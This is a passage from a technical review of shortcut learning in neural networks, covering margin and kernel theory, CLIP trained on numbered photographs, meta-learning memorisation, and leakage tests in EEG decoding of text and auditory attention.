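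The model favors the shortcut because the shortcut's signal is larger, so a unit of weight on it adds ten times as much to the margin as a unit on the target. The model used noise to fit the hundred or so examples where the shortcut fails, much as the networks of Bayat and colleagues did with cows on sand. Puli and colleagues prove that this happens under certain conditions, including that the shortcut fails on at least one training example but on fewer than one in ten.

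That theorem does not cover an exact match, but the max-margin solution is easy to find without noise. When the shortcut is multiplied by B, the smallest weights that give a margin of 1 make the shortcut contribute B²/(B² + 1) and the target 1/(B² + 1). The two-cue model gives the same result with g = B², although Lin and colleagues used squared error, which is lowest when the output equals the target and so does not favor larger margins. With B = 2, both losses give the shortcut 0.8 and the target 0.2, so cross-entropy is not the cause of the shortcut's larger share when the two match one to one.

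The remedy that Puli and colleagues propose has the same limit. They use losses that rise again once a margin exceeds a threshold, which pushes all margins towards the same value. In their linear task, only a model that ignores the shortcut can have equal margins everywhere. The method also reduced shortcut learning on several vision and language tasks. But if the cues never disagree, every mixture with the same sum a + d has equal margins on all the training data, so the remedy does not select between them.

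Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, dispute the diagnosis even for data with exceptions. They use the neural tangent kernel, which measures how much a training step on one input changes the network's output for another. The kernel splits the training error into components that shrink independently, and those with larger eigenvalues shrink faster. In a linear network whose data form clusters, the directions of larger clusters have larger eigenvalues, so the network learns the shortcut first if most of the data contain it.

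The advantage persists after training if the examples within a cluster vary. When the cluster centres are at right angles and one unit from the origin, and the variance is 0.5, Lim and colleagues' formula for squared error gives a weight of 0.47 to the direction of a cluster holding 45% of the data and 0.09 to that of a cluster holding 5%. Without any variance, both would get 1. For this reason, Lim and colleagues warn against the small-variance assumption in Hermann and colleagues' theory.

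They also prove that controlling margins does not always solve the problem. As the penalty on large outputs grows, the boundary between the classes under cross-entropy approaches the boundary under squared error, which already leans towards the majority. They conclude that the tendency towards large margins is not the only cause of shortcut learning.

The two results are compatible because they rest on different assumptions about the data. Puli and colleagues include a cue that predicts the target without noise, so it is possible to give every example the same margin, and only the intended rule does so. In the clusters that Lim and colleagues study, examples vary in every direction, so no linear rule can give them all the same margin. Controlling margins should therefore help most where the intended cue is noise-free and the training data contain exceptions to the shortcut.

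The cues in the two-cue model match exactly on the training data, forming the same pattern of +1 and −1, so the kernel has one component for both rather than one for each. The error in that component shrinks at the rate g + 1. The 4 to 1 split between the cues is visible only on inputs where they disagree.

How an optimiser samples the data may also matter. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* reports that networks trained on coloured digits learned the colour first and the digit later. Smaller batches reduced the final bias towards colour, while random noise in the pictures increased it. The paper's theory predicts that gradient descent on the whole data set favours the shortcut and that small random batches favour the intended cue, if the network already has separate parts for the two. In the two-cue model, batch size makes no difference because every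 example changes the weights in the same ratio.

### When motion is easier to read than colour

The explanations suggest different ways to weaken a shortcut, and these can be tested.

| Explanation | Cue that wins when both always fit | Change that should weaken the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Simplicity bias | The one with the simpler rule | More data, if some examples break the match |
| Availability | The one that is easier to extract | A larger or clearer intended cue |
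| Cross-entropy | The one with the larger scale, as under squared error | A loss that equalises margins, if some examples break the match |
| Neural tangent kernel | The one that contributes more to the kernel | More examples that break the match, or a stronger intended cue |

Xu, Zeng and Paisley (2026), in *Intervention, Not Shared Latents*, tested the effect of making the intended cue clearer while keeping the match exact. They made short videos of a handwritten digit moving in one of eight directions and trained a network to predict a sound that depended only on the direction. In training, each direction had its own colour. The starting position was random and the digit's identity was irrelevant, so the network could rely on motion or on colour. For the test, they chose the colour independently of the direction.

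When the digit moved a long way through clean frames, the network predicted the right sound with an accuracy of 1.00 even after the colours changed. When it moved about a third as far through noisy frames, accuracy after the colour change was only 0.21, compared with 0.125 for guessing. Accuracy on videos with the original colours was 1.00 in both versions, so an in-distribution test would have shown no difference.

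A second network, trained with a penalty for changing its answer when the same clip was recoloured, reached 0.995 on the hard version, so the short, noisy motion was still readable. Colour matched direction exactly in both versions, but the motion was harder for the network to extract in the hard one, which fits the availability account. These networks were trained with squared error, so a shortcut does not require cross-entropy.

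Colour slightly affected even the network that passed the easy version. Its average squared error rose from 0.0014 to 0.006 when the colours changed, too little to change any answer. A small remaining weight on colour, as in the two-cue model, would produce this rise.

Xu and colleagues also varied the strength of the intended cue in steps, using lists of numbers instead of video. The error after the shift fell smoothly from 0.263, when the signal for the intended cue was 0.2 times as strong as the signal for the shortcut, to 0.0027, when it was 4 times as strong. The two-cue model predicts a decline of about this size. If the intended cue is γ times as strong as the shortcut, the shortcut's weight is 1/(1 + γ²), which falls from 0.96 to 0.06 over this range. The error added by the shift depends on the square of that weight, so it should shrink by a factor of about 270. The measured error,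 minus the 0.001 that remained without any shift, shrank by a factor of about 150.

In further experiments, longer training reduced the error after the shift only when the match was not exact. When the shortcut agreed with the intended cue in all training examples, the error rose from 0.105 after 400 training steps to 0.132 after 6,000. When 1% of the examples had a randomly chosen shortcut value, the error fell from 0.052 to 0.0015 over the same period. Making the network 400 times larger did not help when the match was exact.

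The recovery at 1% seems to conflict with the result from Puli and colleagues, whose linear model kept its shortcut even though a tenth of its examples broke the match. Memorisation is a likely reason for the difference. The linear model trained repeatedly on the same 1,000 examples and could use 298 noise values to fit the exceptions. Xu and colleagues generated their training batches from a simulation, so their network had much less chance to memorise individual exceptions.

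It is hard to predict which motions a network will learn easily. The moving-digit experiment changed both the distance and the noise, so it does not show which mattered more. When Xu and colleagues replaced the digit with a coloured blob that moved across the frame, accuracy after the colour change was 0.52, although no single frame was hard to see. The network still relied partly on colour, even though people would probably call that motion obvious.

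## Controlled demonstrations with shared identifiers and recognisable tasks

Bleeker and colleagues took ordinary captioned photographs and wrote a number on each one and the same number in its captions, creating an exact match between them. They also trained networks on the same photographs without numbers, so the difference in scores shows how much a network fails to learn about the pictures when it can use the numbers to match them to captions. Yin and colleagues studied a related problem in meta-learning, where networks could identify a task from the question alone and ignored the solved examples.

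### Contrastive training with numbered photographs

Contrastive training teaches a network which inputs belong together. An image-text model of this kind has two encoders, one for images and one for captions. Each encoder turns its input into a list of numbers called an embedding, and a pair's score is the similarity of its two embeddings. At each training step, the model receives a batch of matching pairs and compares every image with every caption. The loss for one image is

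−log [exp(s/τ) / Σ exp(sⱼ/τ)],

where s is the similarity between the image and its own caption, the sum covers all the captions in the batch, and τ is a scaling factor. The same calculation then runs from captions to images. This loss, known as InfoNCE, depends only on how well the model picks out the right partner from the batch. If a batch contains one picture of a dog, detecting the dog is enough to match that picture, and learning about the sofa behind it hardly lowers the loss.

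Bleeker and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's CLIP, which had already been trained on 400 million image-text pairs from the web, and trained the smaller VSE++ from scratch. The data came from Flickr30k and MS-COCO, collections of about 31,000 and 123,000 photographs with five captions each. They pasted a six-digit number in handwritten digits across the top of the photograph and added the same digits after the last word of the caption. They picked a random handwritten example of each digit every time, so the network had to recognise the digits and could not rely on an exact pattern of pixels.

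The experiment had four conditions. The first had no numbers. In the second, every photograph had its own number, which also appeared in its five captions. In the third, a control, numbers appeared only on the photographs or only in the captions, which made them useless for matching. In the fourth, the researchers drew numbers at random from a smaller or larger range, so that several pairs in a batch could share one.

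The test was to find the right caption for an image and the right image for a caption. Recall at k is the percentage of searches with a correct answer in the top k results. The recall sum adds recall at 1, 5 and 10 in both directions, so a perfect score is 600.

When the test pairs also had unique numbers, both models scored perfectly. Without numbers in the test, VSE++ scored 3.4 on Flickr30k, compared with 409.0 for the same model trained without numbers. The standard Flickr30k test has 1,000 photographs, so ranking the candidates at random would score about 3.2, which means VSE++ had learned practically nothing about the photographs. CLIP fell from 543.5 to 436.2 on Flickr30k and from 447.5 to 149.4 on MS-COCO. Both scores were lower than before this extra training, so training on the numbered pairs had damaged abilities CLIP already had.

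The control condition is needed because the numbers might do harm even without linking each image to its caption. The digits cover part of the photograph, and a network trained only on numbered inputs might do badly on inputs without numbers. The networks with numbers in only the images or only the captions faced these difficulties too, but CLIP's scores did not fall. VSE++ lost a little when the numbers were only in the captions, mainly on MS-COCO. Nearly all of the damage therefore came from the match between the numbers in the images and those in the captions.

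The experiment with different ranges of numbers shows that the damage is gradual. As the number of bits rose, scores on tests without numbers fell further. With 0 bits, every pair had the same number, and CLIP's scores did not change. There are about 2ⁿ different n-bit numbers, so in a batch of 128 pairs, each 3-bit number would appear on about 16 pairs. A network that read only the digits could narrow the choice to about 16 captions, but would need the content to choose among them. With 10-bit numbers, nearly nine in ten pairs would have a number to themselves. The researchers drew new numbers for each batch, so a network could not simply memorise which number belonged to which photograph and had to learn to compare the digits in the photograph and the caption.

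The numbers were an easier and more accurate cue than the content. Two photographs of surfers may fit the same caption equally well, and even CLIP trained without numbers scored below the maximum of 600. In this respect the experiment is closer to the case of ink marks around skin lesions than to the stars and moons, where shape alone was sufficient. It therefore cannot show how strongly the networks would have preferred the numbers if captions had identified their photographs perfectly.

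### Two partial remedies

Bleeker and colleagues tested two ways to make the networks learn more than the numbers. One of them, latent target decoding, adds a second task to contrastive training. The network must use its embedding of a caption to predict the embedding that Sentence-BERT, a separate language model, gives to the same caption. An embedding that held only the numbers would do badly at this task.

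Before the model computes the loss, implicit feature modification lowers the similarity score of each true pair by a small amount ε and raises the scores of the false pairs by the same amount. The aim is to weaken the features that the network currently uses, so that it has to learn others.

The table gives recall sums on tests without numbers.

| Model and data | Trained without numbers | Trained with numbers | With latent target decoding | With implicit feature modification |
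|---|---|---|---|---|
| VSE++, Flickr30k | 409.0 | 3.4 | 274.6 | 3.2 |
| CLIP, Flickr30k | 543.5 | 436.2 | 463.6 | 495.2 |
| VSE++, MS-COCO | 363.8 | 0.7 | 71.3 | 0.7 |
| CLIP, MS-COCO | 447.5 | 149.4 | 223.4 | 235.5 |

The last column comes from separate runs, whose scores without the remedy differed slightly (for example, 159.4 instead of 149.4 for CLIP on MS-COCO).

Latent target decoding helped in all four cases, though its 27-point gain for CLIP on Flickr30k is uncertain because the three runs without the remedy had a standard deviation of about 12. Implicit feature modification helped CLIP but did nothing for VSE++. This is probably because the modified loss still depends only on similarity scores, so a network can satisfy it by separating the digits more sharply. CLIP started with other useful features that the method could help to preserve, whereas VSE++ had to learn them from scratch.

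### When the question reveals the task

In meta-learning, each task has a support set of solved examples and a query set of new inputs. Pan, Rajak and Shrivastava (2021), in *Meta-Regularization by Enforcing Mutual-Exclusiveness*, describe how a network can learn to ignore the support set. If a query reveals which training task it belongs to, the network can learn one function that answers the queries of every training task without the support set.

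Yin and colleagues call this memorisation, but it differs from memorising single examples. The network still gives right answers for new pictures of the training objects, and fails only on new objects. They define complete memorisation as

I(ŷ; D | x, θ) = 0,

where ŷ is the network's prediction, D the support set, x the query and θ the network's weights. If we know the query and the weights, the support set tells us nothing more about the prediction. Unlike I(Y;S|C), which describes the targets in a data set, this quantity describes what the network does. We could check it by keeping the query fixed, swapping in another support set and seeing whether the prediction changes.

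Yin and colleagues describe a hypothetical system that suggests prescriptions. Each patient is a task, the current symptoms are the query, and the support set is a record of how the patient responded to earlier prescriptions. In training, the system could learn to recognise each patient and memorise what works for them. It would then make excellent suggestions for those patients without using their medical histories. It would also ignore a new patient's history, and would do no better than a system that pooled everyone's data. Developers can often prevent memorisation by shuffling the labels between tasks, but they cannot assign random drugs to symptoms.

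In the simplest experiment, the network was given a few points from a sine curve (the support set) and had to predict others. The training curves had 20 different heights. The researchers tested two methods: MAML, which adjusts the network's weights by a few steps of gradient descent on the support set, and conditional neural processes (CNP), which condense the support set into a summary for the network to use. Both methods handled the task easily. The researchers then added an input that gave the height of the curve correctly throughout training but was random in the test, a conflict test. This input made both methods worse at learning new tasks. CNP relied on it instead of the points, with an average squared error of about 0.9. MAML still made some use of the points, but it adapted slowly and did much worse than before.

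### A penalty on stored information

Yin and colleagues limit the task information in the weights by adding random noise to them and training on

prediction loss + β × KL(q(θ) ‖ r(θ)).

Here q(θ) is the distribution of the noisy weights and r(θ) is a fixed normal distribution centred on zero. The KL divergence measures how much the two distributions differ, and gives an upper limit on how much information about the training tasks the weights can hold. The penalty applies only to weights that the network does not use to adapt to the support set, so it does not limit how the network processes the solved examples in that set. The network memorises the tasks if β is too small, and cannot store enough to do any of them if β is too large.

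An alternative version limits how much information passes from the query to the prediction, but it sometimes failed. Yin and colleagues suspect that the network worked out the answer before this bottleneck and passed only the answer through, which takes few bits.

The table shows results on new tasks with the penalty on the weights. The rotation task uses 50 training objects and 15 new ones, with angles on a scale from 0 to 10. Omniglot is a collection of handwritten characters, and MiniImagenet is a small set of photographs. For both datasets, each class kept the same label throughout training, and the network saw one labelled example per class.

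| Task and method | Measure | No penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation, MAML | squared error | 5.39 | 2.26 |
| Rotation, CNP | squared error | 8.48 | 2.89 |
| Omniglot, 20 classes, MAML | accuracy | 7.8% | 83.3% |
| MiniImagenet, 5 classes, MAML | accuracy | 26.3% | 43.6% |

If the angles are evenly spread, always answering 5 would give a squared error of about 8.3, so CNP without the penalty was no better than a constant guess. Weight decay, a standard regulariser that keeps weights small, reduced its error only to 6.86. On Omniglot, where guessing gives 5%, the penalty turned a classifier that was close to guessing into a useful one. The MiniImagenet result is less impressive because a simple nearest-neighbour method, which picks the class of the most similar example, scored 41.1%.

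The Omniglot experiment also provides direct evidence that the network did not use the support set. On the training tasks, MAML without the penalty answered 99.2% of queries correctly before adapting to any solved examples. With the penalty, it answered 5.0% correctly at that point, the same rate as guessing, so its later accuracy had to come from the examples.

In the rotation task, some runs ended in memorisation and others in proper adaptation, depending on the random start and the order of the data. The runs that memorised had lower training error, so a developer who kept the run with the lowest error would have chosen one that had memorised. But Rajendran and colleagues' networks avoided memorisation when training stopped at the right time.

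When MAML ignores the support sets, adapting to them barely changes its weights, so the weights for different tasks end up almost the same. Pan and colleagues therefore tried a different penalty, which favours different weights for different tasks, and report an accuracy gain of about 36% on Omniglot. This approach is less direct, since weights can differ between tasks in ways that do not help with the queries.

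### A unique key and a redundant input

Each number in the captioned photographs identifies one photograph and its captions but contains no information about the scene, so a developer who noticed the numbers could delete them without losing anything. In the rotation task, the identifying cue can't be deleted, because the network needs the picture to determine the angle and that same picture identifies the object. The same problem arises with the camera images of a robot at the four tables.

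The two cases also need different remedies. To match numbers, a network only has to recognise ten digits and compare them, however many pairs there are. Memorising the standard positions of objects takes more information with every object. The penalty of Yin and colleagues therefore works against the shortcut in the rotation task, and training on more objects should help for the same reason. With the numbered photographs, the same penalty would probably favour the shortcut, since reading digits takes far less information than understanding pictures and sentences. Latent target decoding helps there because it gives the network a task that it cannot do from the digits alone.

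### Whether planted cues exaggerate the problem

Real captions do not end in six-digit numbers that also appear on the photograph, so the experiments may overstate the danger. Bleeker and colleagues acknowledge that the numbers are unrelated to the content, and that their results may not extend beyond the two models, two data sets and one loss function they tested.

Other planted cues have done less damage. *Self-Supervision on Images and Text Reduces Reliance on Visual Shortcut Features (2022)* describes chest X-rays with watermarks that indicated the diagnosis. Networks relied on the watermarks less if they had first learned to match X-rays with text, as CLIP does. The paper attributes this to text containing more detail than a yes-or-no label. The watermarks were also only on the images, so a network could not use them to match an image with its text, as it could with the numbers. Even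 so, the CLIP-style model failed on almost half of the adversarial examples.

The total collapse of VSE++ probably required a cue that was perfectly reliable and present in every pair, but weaker versions of the same problem occur in unaltered data. *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text* (Lin, He and colleagues, 2023) examined nearly two billion pairs from LAION-2B, a collection of web images and captions. About 55% of the images contained text, and in a third of all pairs the image contained at least one word from the caption. A model can match such pairs by reading the text in the image, much as CLIP matched the numbers.

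To measure the effect, they trained image-text models on subsets of three million pairs, all with text in the image. Models with a ResNet-50 image encoder reached 19.3% accuracy on ImageNet when trained on pairs where none of the caption's words appeared in the image, and 1.2% when all of them did. A model trained on randomly chosen pairs scored 20.4%, so text in the image lowered accuracy only slightly unless the caption repeated it, which agrees with the one-sided control of Bleeker and colleagues. The comparison is less well controlled than theirs because captions that are printed in full tend to be shorter and may provide less training signal anyway.

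Larger models also respond strongly to printed words. *Not What You Asked For (2026)* reports that misleading text in images lowered the accuracy of 99 vision-language models by an average of 26% on the SCAM benchmark.

The way people write captions can also create a shortcut. In *CLIP Is Shortsighted*, Lavoie, Mahmoud and colleagues (2026) point out that long captions usually open with a one-sentence summary, which often suffices to match the caption to its image. They tested Long-CLIP, a version of CLIP trained further on long captions. Its retrieval score fell by 17.1 points when they removed the first sentence and by 9.7 when they swapped it with the fourth. The swap is better evidence of a shortcut, because removing the summary also removes information. Google's SigLIP2 lost 8.5 points when they swapped the first two sentences.

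Tonmoy (2026), in *Discriminative Axis, Not Data Volume*, found a similar effect in a model that matches sounds with text. Adding a large amount of speech to the training data raised the model's accuracy on spoken keywords from 13% to 89% but lowered its accuracy on emotions from 35% to 21%. Further training on 29,428 clips whose captions named an emotion or a vocal sound such as laughter made no difference. The captions also mentioned ducks, trains or rain, so the model could match them without using the tone of voice. Training on only 7,442 clips of actors speaking the same twelve sentences in different moods raised emotion recognition to 51%. Tonmoy then changed the captions of the larger set so that they differed only in emotion, and accuracy rose by 8.9 points with the same audio.

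In medical data, the contrastive loss can reward a network for using identifiers even when nobody has planted any. Gao, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Contrastive Targets in Radiology Language-Image Pretraining*, note that many reports in a batch may be true of the same X-ray, since "no pleural effusion" fits every patient without fluid around the lungs. If eight reports fit an image equally well, a network that uses only the medical findings can give the paired report a probability of at most one in eight, so its loss on that image cannot fall below log 8, or about 2.1. To reduce the loss further, the network has to use something that singles out the paired report, such as its wording or a marker on the image.

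Experiments by Gao and colleagues support this account. As training continued, the loss kept falling, but the model got better at classifying X-rays and then got worse. The share of cases in which it correctly located an enlarged heart fell from 0.394 at its best to 0.213 at the end, and its response shifted towards markers and medical devices. An ordinary classifier trained on the same images did not decline, so general overfitting is an unlikely cause. When Gao and colleagues trained on single sentences and counted every sentence that was true of an image as a match, the decline almost disappeared. They expect the problem to be much smaller with web captions, because a typical web caption fits few images other than its own.

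## How good scores hide a mapping that was never learned

Both image-text models scored perfectly on numbered photographs, although VSE++ had learned almost nothing about what the photographs showed. Researchers face the same problem whenever they train a network to connect two kinds of data, such as brain recordings and text. To tell whether the network has learned the connection, they need to know what score it could reach without learning it.

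### Why a falling loss is weak evidence

Let X be the input that the network should learn to read, Y the target, and A everything else the network has to go on, such as the earlier words of a sentence. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for text, measures in bits how unexpected the right answer was. A network that uses only A can lower it to H(Y|A), and one that also uses X can lower it to H(Y|A,X). The difference between the two is

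H(Y|A) − H(Y|A,X) = I(Y;X|A),

and only this part of the fall requires X. Suppose a network chooses each word from a vocabulary of 32,768, so that blind guessing costs 15 bits per word. If the earlier words leave 5 bits of uncertainty, the loss can fall by 10 bits while the network ignores X completely. The network has learned something, but only about the language.

A loss below H(Y|A) on new examples would show that the network uses something in X. But if a cue in X determines the target throughout the data, even zero loss or a perfect in-distribution score doesn't show that the network uses anything besides that cue. The same is true of robot benchmarks that always pair one scene with one instruction.

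### Four tests

Four kinds of test can provide the missing evidence.

| Test | What the researchers change | What a good result rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | They replace the input with random numbers | The network does not need the input | It may use a shortcut cue in the input |
| Cue removal | They delete or equalise a suspected cue | The network needs that cue | It may use another cue |
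| Conflict test | They make the cue and the intended cue indicate different answers | The cue decides the answer | It may still have some influence |
| Whole groups held out | They keep each trial, person or story entirely in training or entirely in the test | The network only recognises familiar groups | It may use a cue that all groups share |

The noise test is most informative when researchers also train a network on noise. If they use noise only at test time, the score may drop just because unfamiliar input disrupted the network. A network trained on noise shows what score is possible without the real input. If a network trained on real input scores no higher, it has not used that input, although a different network might.

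To remove a cue, researchers have to know what it is and remove it completely, which von Osten's small blinders failed to do. It is often easier to leave the suspected cue in place and destroy the intended information. If the score stays the same, the cue was enough to produce it.

Holding out whole groups works even when nobody has identified the cue, but a low score is hard to interpret. Li and Tao (2026), in *Leakage-Audited Benchmarking Reveals Limited Evidence …*, tested 13 methods that use brain recordings to identify which of five vowels a person heard. Each test used a person who was absent from training. The best method scored 21.5%, compared with 20% for guessing, and none was significantly better than guessing after correction for the number of methods. The methods may have learned features peculiar to the people in training, or the signal may have been too weak for them to learn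 anything, and the score alone does not distinguish these explanations.

### Text from brain recordings

Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Researchers hope to turn these recordings into text for people who cannot speak. Much of their work uses ZuCo, a collection of recordings of people reading film reviews and Wikipedia sentences. *A Survey on Bridging EEG Signals and Generative AI* (Shukla, Torres and colleagues, 2025) lists 12 participants for ZuCo's first version and 18 for its second, and notes that the field has no standard benchmarks.

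*Are EEG-to-Text Models Working?* (Jo, Yang and colleagues, 2024) examined a design that Wang and Ji published in 2022. An encoder turns the EEG for each word into an embedding, and BART, a language model already trained on other English text, uses the embeddings to write the sentence. BART writes one word at a time, and each choice depends on the words before it. During training, developers usually supply the correct earlier words instead of the model's own. This practice, called teacher forcing, speeds up training. But Wang and Ji also supplied the correct words during testing, which the user of a real device could not do, because those words are what the device is supposed to find.

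Jo and colleagues trained one version of the system on EEG and another on random numbers, then tested each on both. They scored the output with BLEU-1, roughly the percentage of its words that also occur in the true sentence.

| Trained on | Tested on | BLEU-1 with correct earlier words | BLEU-1 with the model's own earlier words |
|---|---|---|---|
| EEG | EEG | 39.31 | 13.69 |
| EEG | Noise | 39.34 | 13.87 |
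| Noise | EEG | 39.67 | 14.05 |
| Noise | Noise | 39.69 | 14.22 |

Replacing the EEG with noise did not lower the score, but withholding the correct earlier words cut it by about two thirds. For one film review, without those words, the system trained on EEG wrote that a man had been elected to the US House of Representatives in 1946, and the system trained on noise wrote about a man's degree from the University of Virginia. When given the correct earlier words, both systems produced the same garbled sentence, which contained a few of the right words.

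The score came from the supplied words and BART's expectations about English, not from a one-to-one key like the numbers on the photographs. Jo and colleagues put different sentences in the training and test sets, so the system could not have looked up a test sentence by recognising its recording, and random numbers contain nothing to recognise. In the notation above, the system predicted Y from A and made no measurable use of X.

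The results were slightly different for T5, one of the three language models they tried. Without the supplied words, it scored 16.64 when trained and tested on EEG, and 15.54 when trained and tested on noise. On another combination of reading tasks, the scores were 16.76 and 16.26. Jo and colleagues treat all their results as consistent with the models not using the EEG. The T5 differences are small, and without repeated runs it is hard to tell whether they reflect a weak signal or chance.

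Their experiment also leaves open whether EEG contains information about sentences that a better method could use. Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Is EEG-to-Text Feasible in Real-World Scenarios?*, repeated the noise comparison on ZuCo with eight models and again found no significant difference. They suspected the data were part of the problem, because a person's EEG changes from day to day and ZuCo does not repeat sentences across sessions. So they recorded two people over eight days, who read each sentence and then silently recalled it word by word, returning to the same sentence 4 or 16 times.

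The researchers also had the models predict the sentence's embedding, which is easier than writing the sentence. The correlation between the predicted and true embeddings was 0.15 to 0.17 for six of the eight models, compared with 0.05 to 0.07 for noise. When they replaced the repetitions with new sentences and kept the total length of the recordings the same, the models did hardly better with EEG than with noise.

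This is better evidence of a usable signal than anything from ZuCo, but it only covers familiar sentences. The test recordings came from different sessions than the training recordings but used the same sentences, so a model could do well by recognising the pattern that a known sentence produces in a known person. Adding training sentences that were not in the test brought no further improvement, which fits this interpretation.

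Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping the BLEU Trap*, tried to make a model depend on the EEG without supplying correct words. Their system, SemKey, first estimates four properties of the sentence from the EEG: its topic, sentiment, length and how predictable its words are. It then puts these estimates into a prompt for a language model. The layers connecting the two parts let the language model draw information only from the EEG while generating text.

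SemKey's output was closer in meaning to the true sentence than to 23 others in 16.2% of cases, compared with 4.2% for guessing. When noise replaced the EEG at test time, SemKey produced gibberish and recovered only 0.04% of the true sentence's meaningful words, down from 2.71%. An older model wrote the same sentence for every recording, yet it had the highest BLEU-1 score under standard scoring, 11.9 compared with 9.0 for SemKey. The trap in the paper's title is that common words such as "the" and "was" are enough to get such a score.

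SemKey's collapse on noise shows that its output depends on the EEG, but not that it decodes the sentence. The topic labels have only two values, which match ZuCo's division into film reviews and factual text. If both types were equally common, knowing the type for certain would raise the chance of picking the right sentence out of 24 to about 8.3%. Topic alone therefore cannot explain the 16.2%, but it may explain a good part of it, and sentence length may explain some of the rest. The encoder also receives labels for the participant and the data set, which could partly indicate the type of text. A version trained on noise with the same labels would show how much they contribute. Even with real EEG, SemKey missed more than 97% of the meaningful words.

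### Which speaker a listener attends to

Hearing aids amplify every voice in a noisy room. A better device might use EEG to detect which speaker the wearer is attending to and amplify only that one. In a typical experiment, a person hears two people talking at once and attends to one of them throughout a trial, which is an unbroken recording that can last several minutes. The target is therefore the same for the whole trial, so a network can predict it by recognising the trial.

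Recognising a trial is easy because EEG drifts slowly, for example as the contact between electrodes and skin changes. In the sentence data of Zhang and colleagues, recordings of different sentences made close together were more alike (21.5% similarity) than recordings of the same sentence made on different days (18.3%).

Many studies have used a within-trial split, which trains a network on one part of each trial and tests it on another. In *CoupleFlow*, Alavi and Williamson (2026) compared this with a stricter split that keeps each trial whole and puts all trials with the same speech on the same side, so that no test speech occurs in training. They retrained three recent classifiers, DARNet, DBPNet and ListenNet, which use only EEG to predict whether the attended speaker is on the left or the right. The ranges below cover the three classifiers, and guessing gives 50% accuracy.

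| Data set | Within-trial split, 1 s of EEG | Whole groups held out, 1 s | Whole groups held out, 5 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| DTU | 66–75% | 51–54% | 51–55% |
| ESAA | 85–92% | 56–60% | 59–62% |
| Fuglsang'20 | 83–89% | 67–71% | 69–71% |
| 255-electrode set | 99% | 41–47% | 40–46% |
| KU Leuven | 97–98% | 42–52% | 44–54% |

The KU Leuven figures for whole groups are unreliable because each listener's test data contained only one side. On the 255-electrode set, accuracy fell from near perfect to below chance. Under the strict split, the classifiers did best on Fuglsang'20, but they may have done so by detecting where listeners were looking. People tend to look towards the person they are listening to in every trial, so holding out whole trials does not remove that cue.

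The strict split keeps both the test trials and the test stories out of training, and Alavi and Williamson measured the effect of each separately. Allowing the same stories in training and test raised accuracy by at most 2 points on the KU Leuven and DTU datasets. Allowing parts of the same trial in both raised the accuracy of Alavi and Williamson's own earlier decoders by 16.7 to 31.5 points. The inflated scores therefore came mainly from recognizing the trial, not the speech.

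Their own decoder, CoupleFlow, turns the EEG and each speaker's sound into signals that vary over time, then chooses the speaker whose signal correlates better with the EEG signal. The correlation subtracts each signal's average, so a constant feature that only identifies the trial favours neither speaker. With whole groups held out, CoupleFlow scored 59–64% on the five data sets with 1 second of EEG and 69–80% with 5 seconds.

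A decoder that really follows attention should improve with longer recordings, because each second adds evidence. Alavi and Williamson derive the approximate rule

accuracy = Φ(κ√T),

where T is the length in seconds, κ measures how much evidence a second provides, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. On DTU, CoupleFlow's average accuracy was 61.4% at 1 second, which gives a κ of 0.29. The rule then predicts 74% at 5 seconds and 90% at 20. The measured values were 76.2% and 90.6%. The three classifiers barely improved from 1 to 5 seconds, as one would expect if they were identifying a trial that looks much the same throughout.

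Alavi and Williamson also shifted the EEG by at least 2 seconds relative to the sound, which destroyed the information the model was meant to use but left the trial recognisable. CoupleFlow's accuracy fell to chance, as it did when they used the same listener's EEG from another trial.

Shin, Choi and Lee (2026), in *Breaking Shortcut Learning for Cross-Trial EEG-Guided Target Speech Extraction …*, had run a similar test in June on NeuroHeed, a network that receives EEG and the mixed sound and is meant to return only the attended voice. With a within-trial split of the KU Leuven data, NeuroHeed returned the right voice 86.9% of the time. When they replaced each piece of test EEG with another from the same trial, recorded at least 30 seconds earlier or later, the accuracy was 86.6%.

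Next, they retrained NeuroHeed with the EEG of each trial paired with the sound of a different trial. The EEG now contained no information about the sound it was paired with, but NeuroHeed still scored 86.8% on new parts of the mismatched trials. It had learned to use the EEG as an arbitrary label for the trial, much as CLIP used the handwritten numbers. A simple linear classifier could also identify which of the eight trials a piece of EEG came from, with an accuracy of 55 to 76% depending on the trial, compared with 12.5% for guessing.

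Replacing the EEG with noise would probably not have been enough to expose this shortcut. Each mixture of voices occurs in two trials with opposite targets, so the target cannot be determined from the sound alone. Without the EEG, NeuroHeed could not have identified the trial, and its accuracy should have fallen to about 50%. That drop would have looked like proof that the model was decoding attention from the EEG.

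When Shin and colleagues held out whole trials, NeuroHeed scored 37.6% on average, with a standard deviation of 36 points between runs. The runs may have differed so much because, according to their list of trials, every listener attended to the same speaker in all four test trials. A network that always picked the same speaker would score either 100% or 0%, depending on which speaker it picked. Holding out whole groups is therefore not enough if the target is the same in every test group.

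Their remedy, TRUST-TSE, trains the network in two stages. In the first, contrastive training, an encoder has to match each piece of EEG with the speech the listener was attending to at that moment. The wrong options are other passages by the same speaker from the same trial, so recognising the trial does not help. This applies splitting to the training task itself. In the second stage, the researchers freeze the EEG encoder and train the part that extracts the voice. They give more weight to pieces of EEG that clearly match one of the voices. When the EEG matches the ignored voice better, they make that voice the target, so that the network keeps following the EEG.

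| Network | KU Leuven, new trials | DTU, new trials |
|---|---|---|
| NeuroHeed | 37.6% | 55.8% |
| M3ANet, another recent network | 48.4% | 50.2% |
| TRUST-TSE | 62.3% | 70.4% |
| TRUST-TSE, test EEG shuffled within the trial | 45.0% | 49.5% |
| TRUST-TSE, trained on EEG from other trials | 48.7% | 50.1% |

The last two rows matter most for KU Leuven. Shuffling the EEG lowered TRUST-TSE's accuracy, which would not have happened if the model had merely picked the speaker who was always right in the test. The evidence that specially chosen wrong options help is more mixed. On 5-second pieces from KU Leuven, the first stage scored 65.6% with them and 64.1% with ordinary options from the whole batch. They mainly improved stability, reducing the standard deviation from 7.8 to 2.1 points. When the wrong options were only the ignored speaker's passages, which again makes the trial a useful cue,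 the score was 39.6%.

A device that is right 62% or 70% of the time would not help its wearer much, but unlike the 86.9%, these figures measure an ability that carries over to new trials, which a practical device needs.

### Descriptions of a model's internal activations

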